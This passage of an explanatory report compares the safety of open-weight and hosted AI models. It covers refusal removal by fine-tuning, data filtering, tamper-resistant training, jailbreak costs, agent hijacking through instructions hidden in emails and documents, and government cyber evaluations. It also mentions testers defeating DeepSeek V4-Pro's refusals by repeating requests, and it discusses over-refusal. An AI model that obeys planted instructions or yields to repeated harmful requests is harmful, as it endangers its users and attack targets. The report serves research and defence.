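| Qwen3 8B, science | 23.7%, 6.8% | 77.7%, 5.7% | 75.9%, 9.7% | 67.8%, 6.6% |

For Llama on mathematics, SafeLoRA more than halved the rate of harmful answers and reduced accuracy by less than one point. For the larger Qwen model on science, both SafeLoRA versions were less accurate and more harmful than the ordinary version. A team can't assume a repair that worked on one model and task will work on another.

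### Filtering the tuning data

Reddy and colleagues used their gradient scores to remove the most suspicious 20% of the Tülu 3 data. They then fine-tuned three small models on the rest and attacked them with automatically optimised jailbreaks. For comparison, they trained the models on the full data and on a version without the 20% that a judge model rated least safe.

| Attack success rate | Full data | Filtered by judge model | Filtered by gradient |
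|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The judge's filter made almost no difference, which supports the idea that the damaging examples don't look harmful. The gradient filter helped all three models and mostly preserved their general abilities. Reddy and colleagues describe the improvement as "up to 22%", but this is relative, and Qwen's attack success rate fell by 10.7 percentage points. Even after filtering, at least 30% of the attacks succeeded against each model.

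### Patching a model after fine-tuning

Filtering does not help a company that downloads someone else's fine-tuned model without its training data. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) proposes a patch instead, a small change to the weights that should strengthen refusal. The patch is calculated from how the internal activity of the maker's original tuned model differs between harmful and harmless prompts. The company can add the same patch to other models derived from that original without further training, and remove it if it causes problems.

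Han and Takahashi first tested public derivatives of two small models and found that fine-tuning did not consistently make them less safe. On average, the Llama derivatives were less safe than the original Llama model. The Qwen derivatives were about as safe as the original Qwen model but refused many more harmless requests.

The next table shows the average scores for Llama 3.2 1B, with two rival patches for comparison. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

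| | Safety | Harmless requests accepted | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tuned model | 55.8 | 27.4 | 16.9 |
| Eight derivatives, no patch | 50.9 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| With Safety Direction Adapter | 59.3 | 27.9 | 7.3 |
| With RESTA | 56.7 | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| With SafetyLock | 56.6 | 16.2 | 1.1 |

The models counted as derivatives include Meta's raw base model, which never had this safety training. Without it, the average safety loss falls from 4.9 points to about 3.1. One of the other models gained 6.2 safety points without any patch, so a company needs to test the model it plans to use.

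The new patch raised safety the most, but it was less effective or had greater side effects with larger models. With derivatives of Llama 3.1 8B, it raised safety by only 1.3 points and lowered acceptance of harmless requests by 4.4. With a 27-billion-parameter Qwen, it raised safety by 5.6 points but lowered acceptance by 7.6 and general ability by 2.5.

The labels behind these scores were also uncertain. All three judge models agreed on only 22.4% of the answers, and relying on one judge could turn a measured safety gain into a loss. Han and Takahashi didn't test the patch against optimised jailbreaks either. A patch like this could be useful as a quick fix, but the company would still need to test the result.

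### Fine-tuning a model on a provider's servers

Customers can weaken a hosted model's safety training without having its weights. With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private version of the model on them, and the customer uses that version through the provider's interface. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered or had announced such services. It argued that these services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

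Providers can screen the data that users upload. Fraser and colleagues note that OpenAI checks GPT-4o fine-tuning data for explicitly harmful examples. This should stop the crudest misuse, but it's a poor safeguard against accidental loss of safety training, because the data then contains nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues also used ten examples with no explicitly toxic content to make GPT-3.5 Turbo broadly compliant with harmful requests. Running safety tests on the finished model is a better check, because it can reveal a loss whatever the data looked like.

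Unlike a downloaded model, a fine-tuned hosted model runs on the provider's servers, so the provider can filter its answers, monitor its use and shut it down, even though its refusals may be weaker. These safeguards may not all apply to a customer's private version, so customers should ask the provider which ones do.

Some people deliberately remove a model's safeguards, which takes few resources once they have the weights. Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 such models in July 2026, according to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). Deleting one may achieve little, because other people have often copied it. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs identified 3,471 original models of this kind, published between January 2024 and March 2026, which people had repackaged an average of 2.4 times each.

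## Can safety be made to survive after the weights are released?

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to expect some people to remove its refusals and share the result. The developer can't prevent this, but it can try to make the altered copy less dangerous. It can keep hazardous knowledge out of the training text, so that removing the refusals exposes little. It can train the weights so that harmful fine-tuning fails or makes the model useless. It can also attack its own model before release and withhold the weights if the attacked copy is too capable.

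### Leaving the knowledge out

When researchers removed the refusals from Llama 3, the altered models answered biology questions as accurately as before, because they had learned the biology in pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a model from learning it during pretraining. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. They left one model's training text unfiltered and, for the others, removed documents about dual-use biology, meaning research that could serve either medicine or weapons.

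Their filter has two stages. First, software searches every document for terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". Llama 3.3 70B compiled the list from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training set. Second, a small classifier estimates how likely each remaining document is to contain hazardous material, and the software drops those that score above a threshold.

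Out of every million pretraining documents, about 916,000 pass the blocklist and only the other 84,000 go to the classifier, so the classifier used 0.83% as much computing as the training. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors, which would cost about $5,800 at the $2 per processor-hour assumed earlier.

The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For the first 500 billion tokens, they removed everything the blocklist flagged from both filtered versions, without using the classifier. The versions differed only in the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more specialist and instructional text. The strict version dropped 9.36% of those documents and the milder one 4.96%, so the classifier cleared nearly half of what the blocklist had flagged. Many of the documents removed from the earlier text were presumably harmless too.

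### How much tampering the filtered models withstood

Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. On the biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. They therefore set aside questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second test in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare them. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that test. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

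They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subjects. The filtered models still scored low after 10,000 training steps. Safeguards added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps, and often within a few dozen.

The filtered models also still lacked the filtered-out knowledge after the researchers fine-tuned them on ordinary encyclopedia articles. This matters to well-meaning deployers, such as the clinic that trains its assistant on appointment calls. Circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text, quickly stopped working under the same fine-tuning.

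However, 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two processors. The experiment shows that filtering can withstand a brief attempt to restore the knowledge, but not whether it would withstand a well-funded group with weeks of computing and more text. The models were also fairly small. The researchers stopped scaling up once the unfiltered one reached 50% on the biology test, and they didn't train any of them to act as chatbots or agents. Casper and colleagues, several of whom worked on both papers, say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, would need much heavier filtering.

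A filtered model can still use knowledge supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that non-experts would find hard without a certain passage but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the passage. Circuit breaking resisted this better than filtering did, and using both gave the best protection overall. No combination of defenses worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

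How much this weakness matters depends on what the model adds. The researchers point out that someone who already has the right passage can read it without a model's help. An agent that searches hundreds of papers and combines what it finds could add much more. The provider of a hosted model could benefit from the same property by training a filtered model and connecting it to a library of dual-use research only for vetted users. A vaccine laboratory that runs a filtered open-weight model could similarly give it the relevant papers.

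The researchers also tried teaching the models falsehoods by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous documents with errors and mixing these versions into the last stage of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology tests. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

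### Why filtering suits a science better than a habit

Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering can build lasting safeguards when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests, or for some narrow scientific topics.

The difference probably depends on how much a model has to learn. Virology consists of many facts and procedures, most of which appear in recognisable documents, and a model not trained on those documents has to learn them one by one. Compliance takes far less learning. Ten examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo follow nearly any harmful instruction, because it already knew how to follow instructions and only had to stop refusing the harmful ones. Removing documents from the training data can't leave a model able to help with a cover letter but unable to learn to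 help with a fake bank message, because both tasks use the same skill.

If the filtered topic is narrow, a model may be able to work out the missing part from related material that the filter left in, though Casper and colleagues regard this kind of inference as poorly understood. They also list hacking as an open question, because attacking software takes much the same knowledge as defending it.

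Results vary even for biology. Casper and colleagues cite work by OpenAI researchers who found one form of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. Outsiders can't easily tell why filtering worked in *Deep Ignorance* but not in gpt-oss, because developers rarely report in their model cards how much text they removed or how they chose it.

### Rewriting the bad parts of the web

*Safety Pretraining* takes nearly the opposite approach to *Deep Ignorance*. Deleting harmful pages could also remove history and other useful facts, so it rewrites many of the pages to keep the information but change the setting. For example, one page from an online image gallery shows a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child who has seen the picture asks about it, and a parent explains what happened and why it was wrong.

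To find such pages, they had an OpenAI model score a sample of web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5, then trained a small classifier on 10,000 of the results. A Qwen model also scored the text. They kept the higher of the two scores for each page because they would rather flag a harmless page than miss a harmful one. The rewritten text totaled 100 billion tokens. They also turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into the refusal dialogues, and then turned those dialogues into essays that drew morals from them.

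Finally, they inserted a special marker into harmful passages during pretraining, so the model learned to predict the marker where harmful text was likely to follow. When the model writes an answer, the software can compare possible continuations and choose the ones that make the marker least likely.

Together, these measures cut the attack success rate on safety tests from 38.8% to 8.4% in SafeLM, the resulting 1.7-billion-parameter model. Its scores on standard ability tests did not fall, though it refused harmless requests somewhat more often.

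Some parts of this recipe last better than others. The choice among continuations happens in the software that runs the model, so a person with the weights can leave it out. The refusals and moral essays shape the weights themselves, and the habits they teach may hold up better than those taught in a short final stage. But they are still habits, and the model keeps the facts by design. Casper and colleagues count *Safety Pretraining* among the efforts that did not produce durable resistance to tampering. The method does give developers a better-behaved base model to start from, which helps anyone who wants to use the model well.

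### Training against a simulated attacker

Filtering requires a developer to pretrain a new model. Tamper-resistant training (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts from a finished one. Ordinary safety training asks how the model behaves now, while TAR asks how it would behave after someone had fine-tuned it to be harmful. In simplified form, it minimises

loss = λ × average of L_danger(attack(θ)) + μ × L_keep(θ)

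- θ stands for the model's weights, and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, which is a short run of harmful fine-tuning on a copy. The average covers many such attacks.
- L_danger is high when the attacked copy has regained the dangerous behaviour, for example when it predicts hazardous text with confidence.
- L_keep is high when the original model has become worse at ordinary tasks.
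- λ and μ are positive numbers that set how much each part counts.

Suppose training could move the weights to either of two places, A or B. Before any attack, both look equally safe. After a simulated attack, L_danger is 0.9 at A and 0.3 at B, but B is slightly worse at ordinary tasks, with an L_keep of 0.4 against 0.2. If λ and μ are both 1,

loss at A = 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1

loss at B = 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7

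Training therefore selects B. A method that tested only the unattacked model would have selected A, and the developer would have released a model that looked as safe as B but whose safeguards failed much sooner under attack.

Each update takes a lot of computation because the developer must first attack a copy of the model. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the attacked copy would take even more. As an approximation, TAR works out which change would make the attacked copy safer and applies that change to the original.

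B also lost some ordinary ability in the example, which hints at the method's main side effect. O'Brien and colleagues did not use TAR as a comparison because it was expensive to run and easy to get wrong. They cite earlier tests in which models trained with TAR wrote less fluently, lost unrelated abilities and still resisted fine-tuning poorly.

### Models built to break

Another approach accepts that people will fine-tune the model and tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin it. SEAM, a method for building such self-destructing models, relies on the gradients described earlier. Let g_harm be the gradient for harmful examples and g_ordinary the gradient for ordinary ones. The similarity of their directions is

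similarity = (g_harm · g_ordinary) ÷ (length of g_harm × length of g_ordinary)

which runs from 1, when the two point the same way, to −1, when they point in opposite ways. SEAM's objective is, in outline,

loss = L_unlearn + α × L_keep + β × similarity

where L_unlearn pushes the model away from harmful answers, L_keep preserves its normal behaviour, and α and β are positive weights. Minimising the last term turns the two gradients against each other. Sun and colleagues try to remove this kind of conflict between safety and reasoning, while SEAM creates one on purpose. As in their formula, a small training step changes the other loss by about minus the step size times the dot product. If the step size is 0.01 and the dot product is −5, harmful fine-tuning raises the ordinary loss by 0.05, and the model gets a little worse at everything else. In an unprotected model the dot product might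 be +5, and the same step would lower the ordinary loss by the same amount.

The gradients change after many steps or with different training data, and may stop opposing each other. TAR has a related weakness, because it prepares the model for the attacks its developer simulated, and a real attacker can use a different one. An attacker who ruins a copy also loses only computing time, since they can download the original again.

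These methods have done poorly in outside tests. In a May 2026 study, attacks raised the share of harmful requests that protected models complied with from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The wide range suggests that some protections do slow an attacker down. Casper and colleagues argue that such methods can at best do that, because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. Whether the delay is worth a loss of ordinary ability depends partly on what other models are available. If people can easily download an equally capable model without the protection, few will bother to defeat the protected one.

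### Attacking the model before anyone else can

Safeguards may not last, so a developer needs to know what the model could do without them. OpenAI tried to find out before it released gpt-oss in August 2025 by training the model to be as capable as it could make it in biology and hacking. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published with the models, describes this method, which the company calls malicious fine-tuning.

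For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them using reinforcement learning, with access to web browsing. For hacking, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. They then compared the result with OpenAI's o3, a leading closed model at the time, and with open-weight models that were already available.

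The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, which was below the level OpenAI classes as "High" capability in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

This is a much better test than counting refusals, but the result is a lower bound on what the weights can do. Although OpenAI's researchers know their model well and have plenty of computing power, someone may later find better training data or tools, and the weights will still be available to try them on.

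The conclusion also applies only to gpt-oss as compared with the models of mid-2025. It doesn't show that a more capable open-weight model would be safe, even if its developer used the same method. If many developers rely on comparisons with other open-weight models, each release can add only marginally to what is already public, but a dozen such releases can still add up to a large change. A fixed limit on capability, such as OpenAI's "High" level, doesn't rise with each release.

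### GLM-5.3's extra two weeks

A developer can also release a model in stages, first to selected users and then to everyone. Casper and colleagues recommend this because the developer can watch for unexpected uses while there is still time to change its plans. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way in August 2026.

Z.AI had trained the model to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, and the model became better at this than the company had planned. On 14 August, Z.AI announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model, under controlled conditions, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.AI also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and said its models had already found more than 2,400, over 1,000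 of them serious.

The weights of GLM-5.3 were released on 28 August. *GLM-5.3* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, lists the scores from the model card. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5, just ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 83.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, it scored 54.4, more than double its predecessor's 24.4 but still behind both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

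The CyberGym figure is the same one Z.AI had announced two weeks earlier. The company may have reused the number, but the figure is no evidence that the delay made the model less able to find flaws. The delay could also have allowed Z.AI to strengthen the model's refusals, but the company acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. The clearest benefit was that security partners had two weeks to look for flaws with a tool that attackers did not yet have.

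Z.AI's licence also requires organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a security review before they offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). This could lead large cloud companies to add filters and monitoring to the copies they host. Everyone else can run the model, fine-tune it and use it commercially without a review, including the small groups that a licence is least likely to restrain.

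### What Moonshot cut from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to reduce the hacking ability itself. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, is Kimi K3 with much more post-training. As that training grew, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it hacking. According to the summary in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the improvement to security material mixed into the general text used between pretraining and post-training, and to some reinforcement learning tasks that concerned security. Moonshot removed both from the version it meant to publish and kept the general programming tasks.

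It then measured the effect with an in-house test built on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has up to three attempts to make the program run code the model chooses, with the software's usual defences switched on. Constantin also gives Moonshot's scores for the older K3 and for a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek.

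| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Few developers publish a comparison like this one, which shows that the cuts had a real but small effect. The uncut version scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and removing the security data reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. That drop doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

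Two things probably explain why so much of the ability survived. First, Moonshot filtered only the later training, so K3.1 Pro kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining, whereas *Deep Ignorance* filtered from the first token. Second, hacking is a harder subject to separate from harmless skills. A model that can read a large program, find the mistake in it and test a repair has most of what it needs to exploit the mistake, and Moonshot had kept the general programming tasks that teach those skills. This overlap between attack and defence made Casper and colleagues doubt whether filtering could work for hacking.

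Moonshot's stated aim was to keep open weights from extending what AI can do in cyberattacks, but it didn't promise a harmless model. It said that K3.1 Pro remained behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that defenders benefit from open access, for instance when they check old code that nobody has reviewed for security. Moonshot's standard is relative, like OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open-weight models, so it permits more capable open releases as the best closed models improve.

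### The British test of the released model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested K3.1 Pro on three new cyber ranges after the weights came out in November. Cyber ranges are simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June, and was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed the hardest range.

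On a simulated small-company network, K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The network had up-to-date antivirus software and followed basic security guidance. With so few attempts, the difference is not statistically significant, and K3.1 Pro's true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that a successful run cost about $42.

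These results cast some doubt on Moonshot's claim to have stayed behind the best closed models, although the two tests measure different things. Moonshot's test requires a single working exploit, while AISI's ranges require a long series of steps through a network. A model could lose some skill at writing exploits and still do well on the ranges. AISI tested only the released version, so its results can't show how much better the model would have done without the cuts to its skills.

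K3.1 Pro also refused none of the tasks, so AISI needed no jailbreak. Moonshot had reduced the model's ability, but its safety training added no further obstacle in these tests. Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards switched off so that AISI could measure what it could do. The two models were therefore equal in ability, but a stranger could get far more from K3.1 Pro. A customer who asked Anthropic's model to break into a company would normally have to get past its refusals, its filters and Anthropic's account checks, while a person who downloads K3.1 Pro faces none of these.

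In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in offensive hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It judges that the gap has broadly held since. Companies defending their networks therefore have roughly that long to prepare after a closed model first shows a new ability, before anyone can download a model with similar ability. Z.AI's delay added two weeks to that time.

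## How do open and hosted models compare in safety tests?

AISI's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5 measured only the models' abilities. Measuring how much help a member of the public could get from each kind of model requires testing the hosted model with its safeguards on and the open model as a downloader would run it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards agency, ran this kind of test with Z.AI's GLM-5.2 in July 2026.

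### CAISI's test of GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Its overall ability was close to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers with Z.AI's recommended settings. It added no filters, since a self-hosting user starts without any. It did the same with two other Chinese model families, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. It tested the American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus, over the internet with the same safeguards the public gets, including any filters for particular subjects.

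One test used 30 single messages asking for help with cyberattacks, such as developing an exploit or evading common defences. Much security work serves both attackers and defenders, so CAISI gave each message a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI also tried 30 public jailbreaks and kept the one that worked best on GLM-5.2. The model still refused most of the messages under that jailbreak, and the answers it gave tended to contain less relevant detail than its answers without a jailbreak.

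In the next test, which had no such message to refuse, CAISI gave each model ten tasks from ExploitBench. Each task included a vulnerable build of Chrome's JavaScript engine and the patch that fixes it, and the model had up to 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it could. CAISI counted how many turns each model completed before it refused or a filter stopped it. GLM-5.2 never refused. Because there were only ten tasks, its true refusal rate on this kind of work could still be as high as about 30%, but the result differs sharply from that of the first test.

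The likely reason is that GLM-5.2's refusals depend on stated bad intent. That would fit the earlier evidence that refusals learned in chat often fail to carry over to tools. But the developer may have intended this so that the model can help security teams, who write exploits to prove that a flaw is real. We can't tell from a count of refusals whether the cause is a gap in training or a permissive policy, although an attacker who leaves out the motive gets the same help in either case.

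On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones, and its answers were more detailed than theirs. CAISI graded compliance and detail but not accuracy, so some of those detailed answers may have been wrong. It also reported no comparable test with harmless biology questions, so over-refusal could explain part of the American models' lower compliance.

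### Hijacked agents

GLM-5.2 did best on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. CAISI built a simulated office with emails, calendar events and documents, planted attacks in them, and checked whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. None of 31 publicly available attacks ever succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software to repeatedly generate new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of these attacks than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American models. This second test covered only one attacker task and one kind of hiding place, with five runs.

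This may be the most useful result in the assessment for a business that wants to run its own model. In the cyber and biology tests, the user wants to remove the safeguard. A hijacking attack harms the user, who therefore has every reason to keep the safeguard in place. Resistance to hijacking that is built into the weights can therefore protect a self-hosting company in a way that refusals can't protect the public, as long as the company's own fine-tuning doesn't weaken it.

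### Why the refusal results are a lower bound

CAISI left each model's own safety training intact and tested only what people could get by prompting. Someone who holds the weights has another option, so

harmful help available = the larger of (compliance through prompting, compliance after altering the weights)

CAISI measured only the first of these, so it calls its results a lower bound on the true value.

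Altering an open model can greatly increase its compliance with harmful requests. In the largest Llama 3 model that Dombrowski and colleagues altered, compliance rose from 3% to 80%. A test like CAISI's would have found only the 3% rate from before the alteration. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes a similar pattern in a pilot benchmark on terrorist misuse, where altered open-weight models had almost no guardrails left.

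The figures for the American models are minimums too, because a skilled attacker may know better jailbreaks than the 30 public ones. But a customer of a hosted model can't remove its refusals, and the provider can respond to a new jailbreak. GLM-5.2's good score on the 30 malicious messages is some evidence of how it treats casual users, but almost none of how useful it would be to a determined group with its own servers.

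### Two more tests of Chinese open models

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, also tested GLM-5.2. The model refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark with it.

SaferAI's zero for biology looks worse than CAISI's result, in which GLM-5.2 complied less than its Chinese rivals, but the two used different questions. A model has less reason to refuse a dual-use task than a question chosen for being sensitive. The unfinished benchmark also shows why testers who want to compare abilities have to switch the safeguards off, since a model that refuses every task scores zero for ability.

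The British and American institutes did that when they tested Kimi K3 together. They published their findings on 23 July 2026, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. Their work therefore compares the models' abilities and doesn't measure how often the public versions of the American models would have refused. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found that K3's own safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting exploits or offensive operations.

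K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, above GLM-5.2's 24% but well below the leading American models. It did not achieve the most serious outcome, making the target run code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest models did so in 20 tasks on average.

The institutes also tested models on a cyber range called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines and a chain of 32 steps from first access to full control. They estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, K3 step 17 and the leading American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole chain in one of ten attempts, and the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The range has no defenders or security software, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms, so even a complete run is evidence only about small, poorly protected networks.

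### The gap in months

Scores on different tests are hard to compare, so AISI expresses the difference as time. It finds an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counts the months between their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives these results:

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
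|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

AISI based its estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap on these comparisons. It considers the seven-month figure, which comes from the ranges, weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks, and a model may stall on a range because it plans poorly as well as because it hacks poorly. AISI also didn't try hard to get the best performance from the open models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller. The estimate covers only cyber skills, and AISI warned that it could not predict whether open models would match the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since reached the level of a closed model from June.

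Open models were also much cheaper to run. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. Low prices help a hospital's security team as much as they help a criminal, but they also mean that a gap in ability between models doesn't translate directly into a gap in what someone on a small budget can attempt.

Safety training barely hindered AISI's tests of DeepSeek V4-Pro. The model sometimes refused tasks, mostly ones that involved working out how a compiled program functions, but the testers got past these refusals by repeating the request a few times.

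### Openness or effort?

CAISI's safeguard tests can't show whether open models are less safe because they are open. All the open-weight models in the tests came from Chinese companies, and all the hosted ones came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Besides how the models were released, the two groups differ in how much their developers invest in safety, what the developers want their models to refuse, and whether filters were running.

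Some open-weight models refuse harmful requests very reliably. In the 60-language test described earlier, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b complied with at most 0.5% of them, even without a filter around it. A developer can train an open model to refuse, but can't make those refusals last once the weights are published.

Many developers of open models seem to do less safety testing, or at least publish less about it. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine of those had results published at or before launch (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). The companies may have tested more models privately, so the review is better evidence of low disclosure than of little testing. It also gives no equivalent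 figure for American firms.

In Anthropic's tests, simple jailbreak techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic designed the test and sells a competing product, but its figures for GLM-5.3 are still believable because FAR.AI had similar results with another Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That model's built-in safeguards failed 98% to 100% of the time (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*).

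### Jailbreaks of hosted models

If hosting alone made models hard to misuse, all hosted models should be hard to jailbreak. FAR.AI tested four of them under identical conditions in July 2026. It built software that combines known jailbreak techniques in many ways, then sent the models several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, cyber and similar attacks. It was looking for a universal jailbreak, which it defines as a reusable attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It then estimated how much an attacker with the same software would have to spend to find one.

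*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak, an attack that works in every field, cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding an attack on Grok 4.5 for cyber alone cost $24. The search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. By that estimate, these two models would cost at least 240 times as much to break as Grok 4.5, even though all four models run on their providers' servers.

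The dollar figures describe a low-effort attacker using one toolkit. FAR.AI says that experts would find many more ways to bypass the safeguards, and for some models experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held back some attacks, so a good result doesn't mean a model is secure. The ranking is more informative than the dollar figures because it shows that a weakly protected hosted model can be nearly as easy to misuse as an open one, at least until its provider notices. FAR.AI says that other developers already use defences against every weakness it found.

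*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, a researcher at the UK institute, supports the idea that effort makes the difference. Davies reports that the institute's testers broke every system they tried, but the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. He attributes the improvement to engineering investment. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in models' resistance (R² = 0.097). This weak link doesn't prove that investment caused the improvement, but it does rule out the idea that models become secure simply by becoming more capable.

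### The same weights, with and without guardrails

To find out what hosting contributes, an experimenter would have to keep the model the same and change only its surroundings. The same requests would go to three versions:

- the original weights behind the provider's filters
- the original weights alone
- the weights after someone has removed the refusals

The differences between them separate the safeguards:

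effect of system-level safeguards = compliance of the weights alone − compliance behind the filters

effect of model-level safeguards = compliance of the altered weights − compliance of the weights alone

Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests when it has both filters and safety training, 20% without the filters, and 85% without either. The filters then account for 18 percentage points and the safety training for 65. Someone who downloads the model can run it without either, so the full difference between hosted and open use is 83 points. A test like CAISI's would produce the 20% figure. Testers should also send each version harmless requests to measure over-refusal.

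CAISI could have come closer to this design by also sending its questions to Z.AI's own hosted service. It chose not to use any Chinese provider's service, and notes that results on those services might differ, especially for safeguards.

Dombrowski and colleagues measured the effect of model-level safeguards in Llama 3. The nearest thing to a measurement of system-level safeguards came in November 2026 from Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which tested one DeepSeek model, released on 13 August, with and without additional guardrails. DeepSeek commissioned the work and agreed the fee in advance, but had no say in the tests or their interpretation. The assessment consisted of 36 evaluations, of which 16 measured abilities, 13 the model's behaviour and 7 its resistance to attack, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026).

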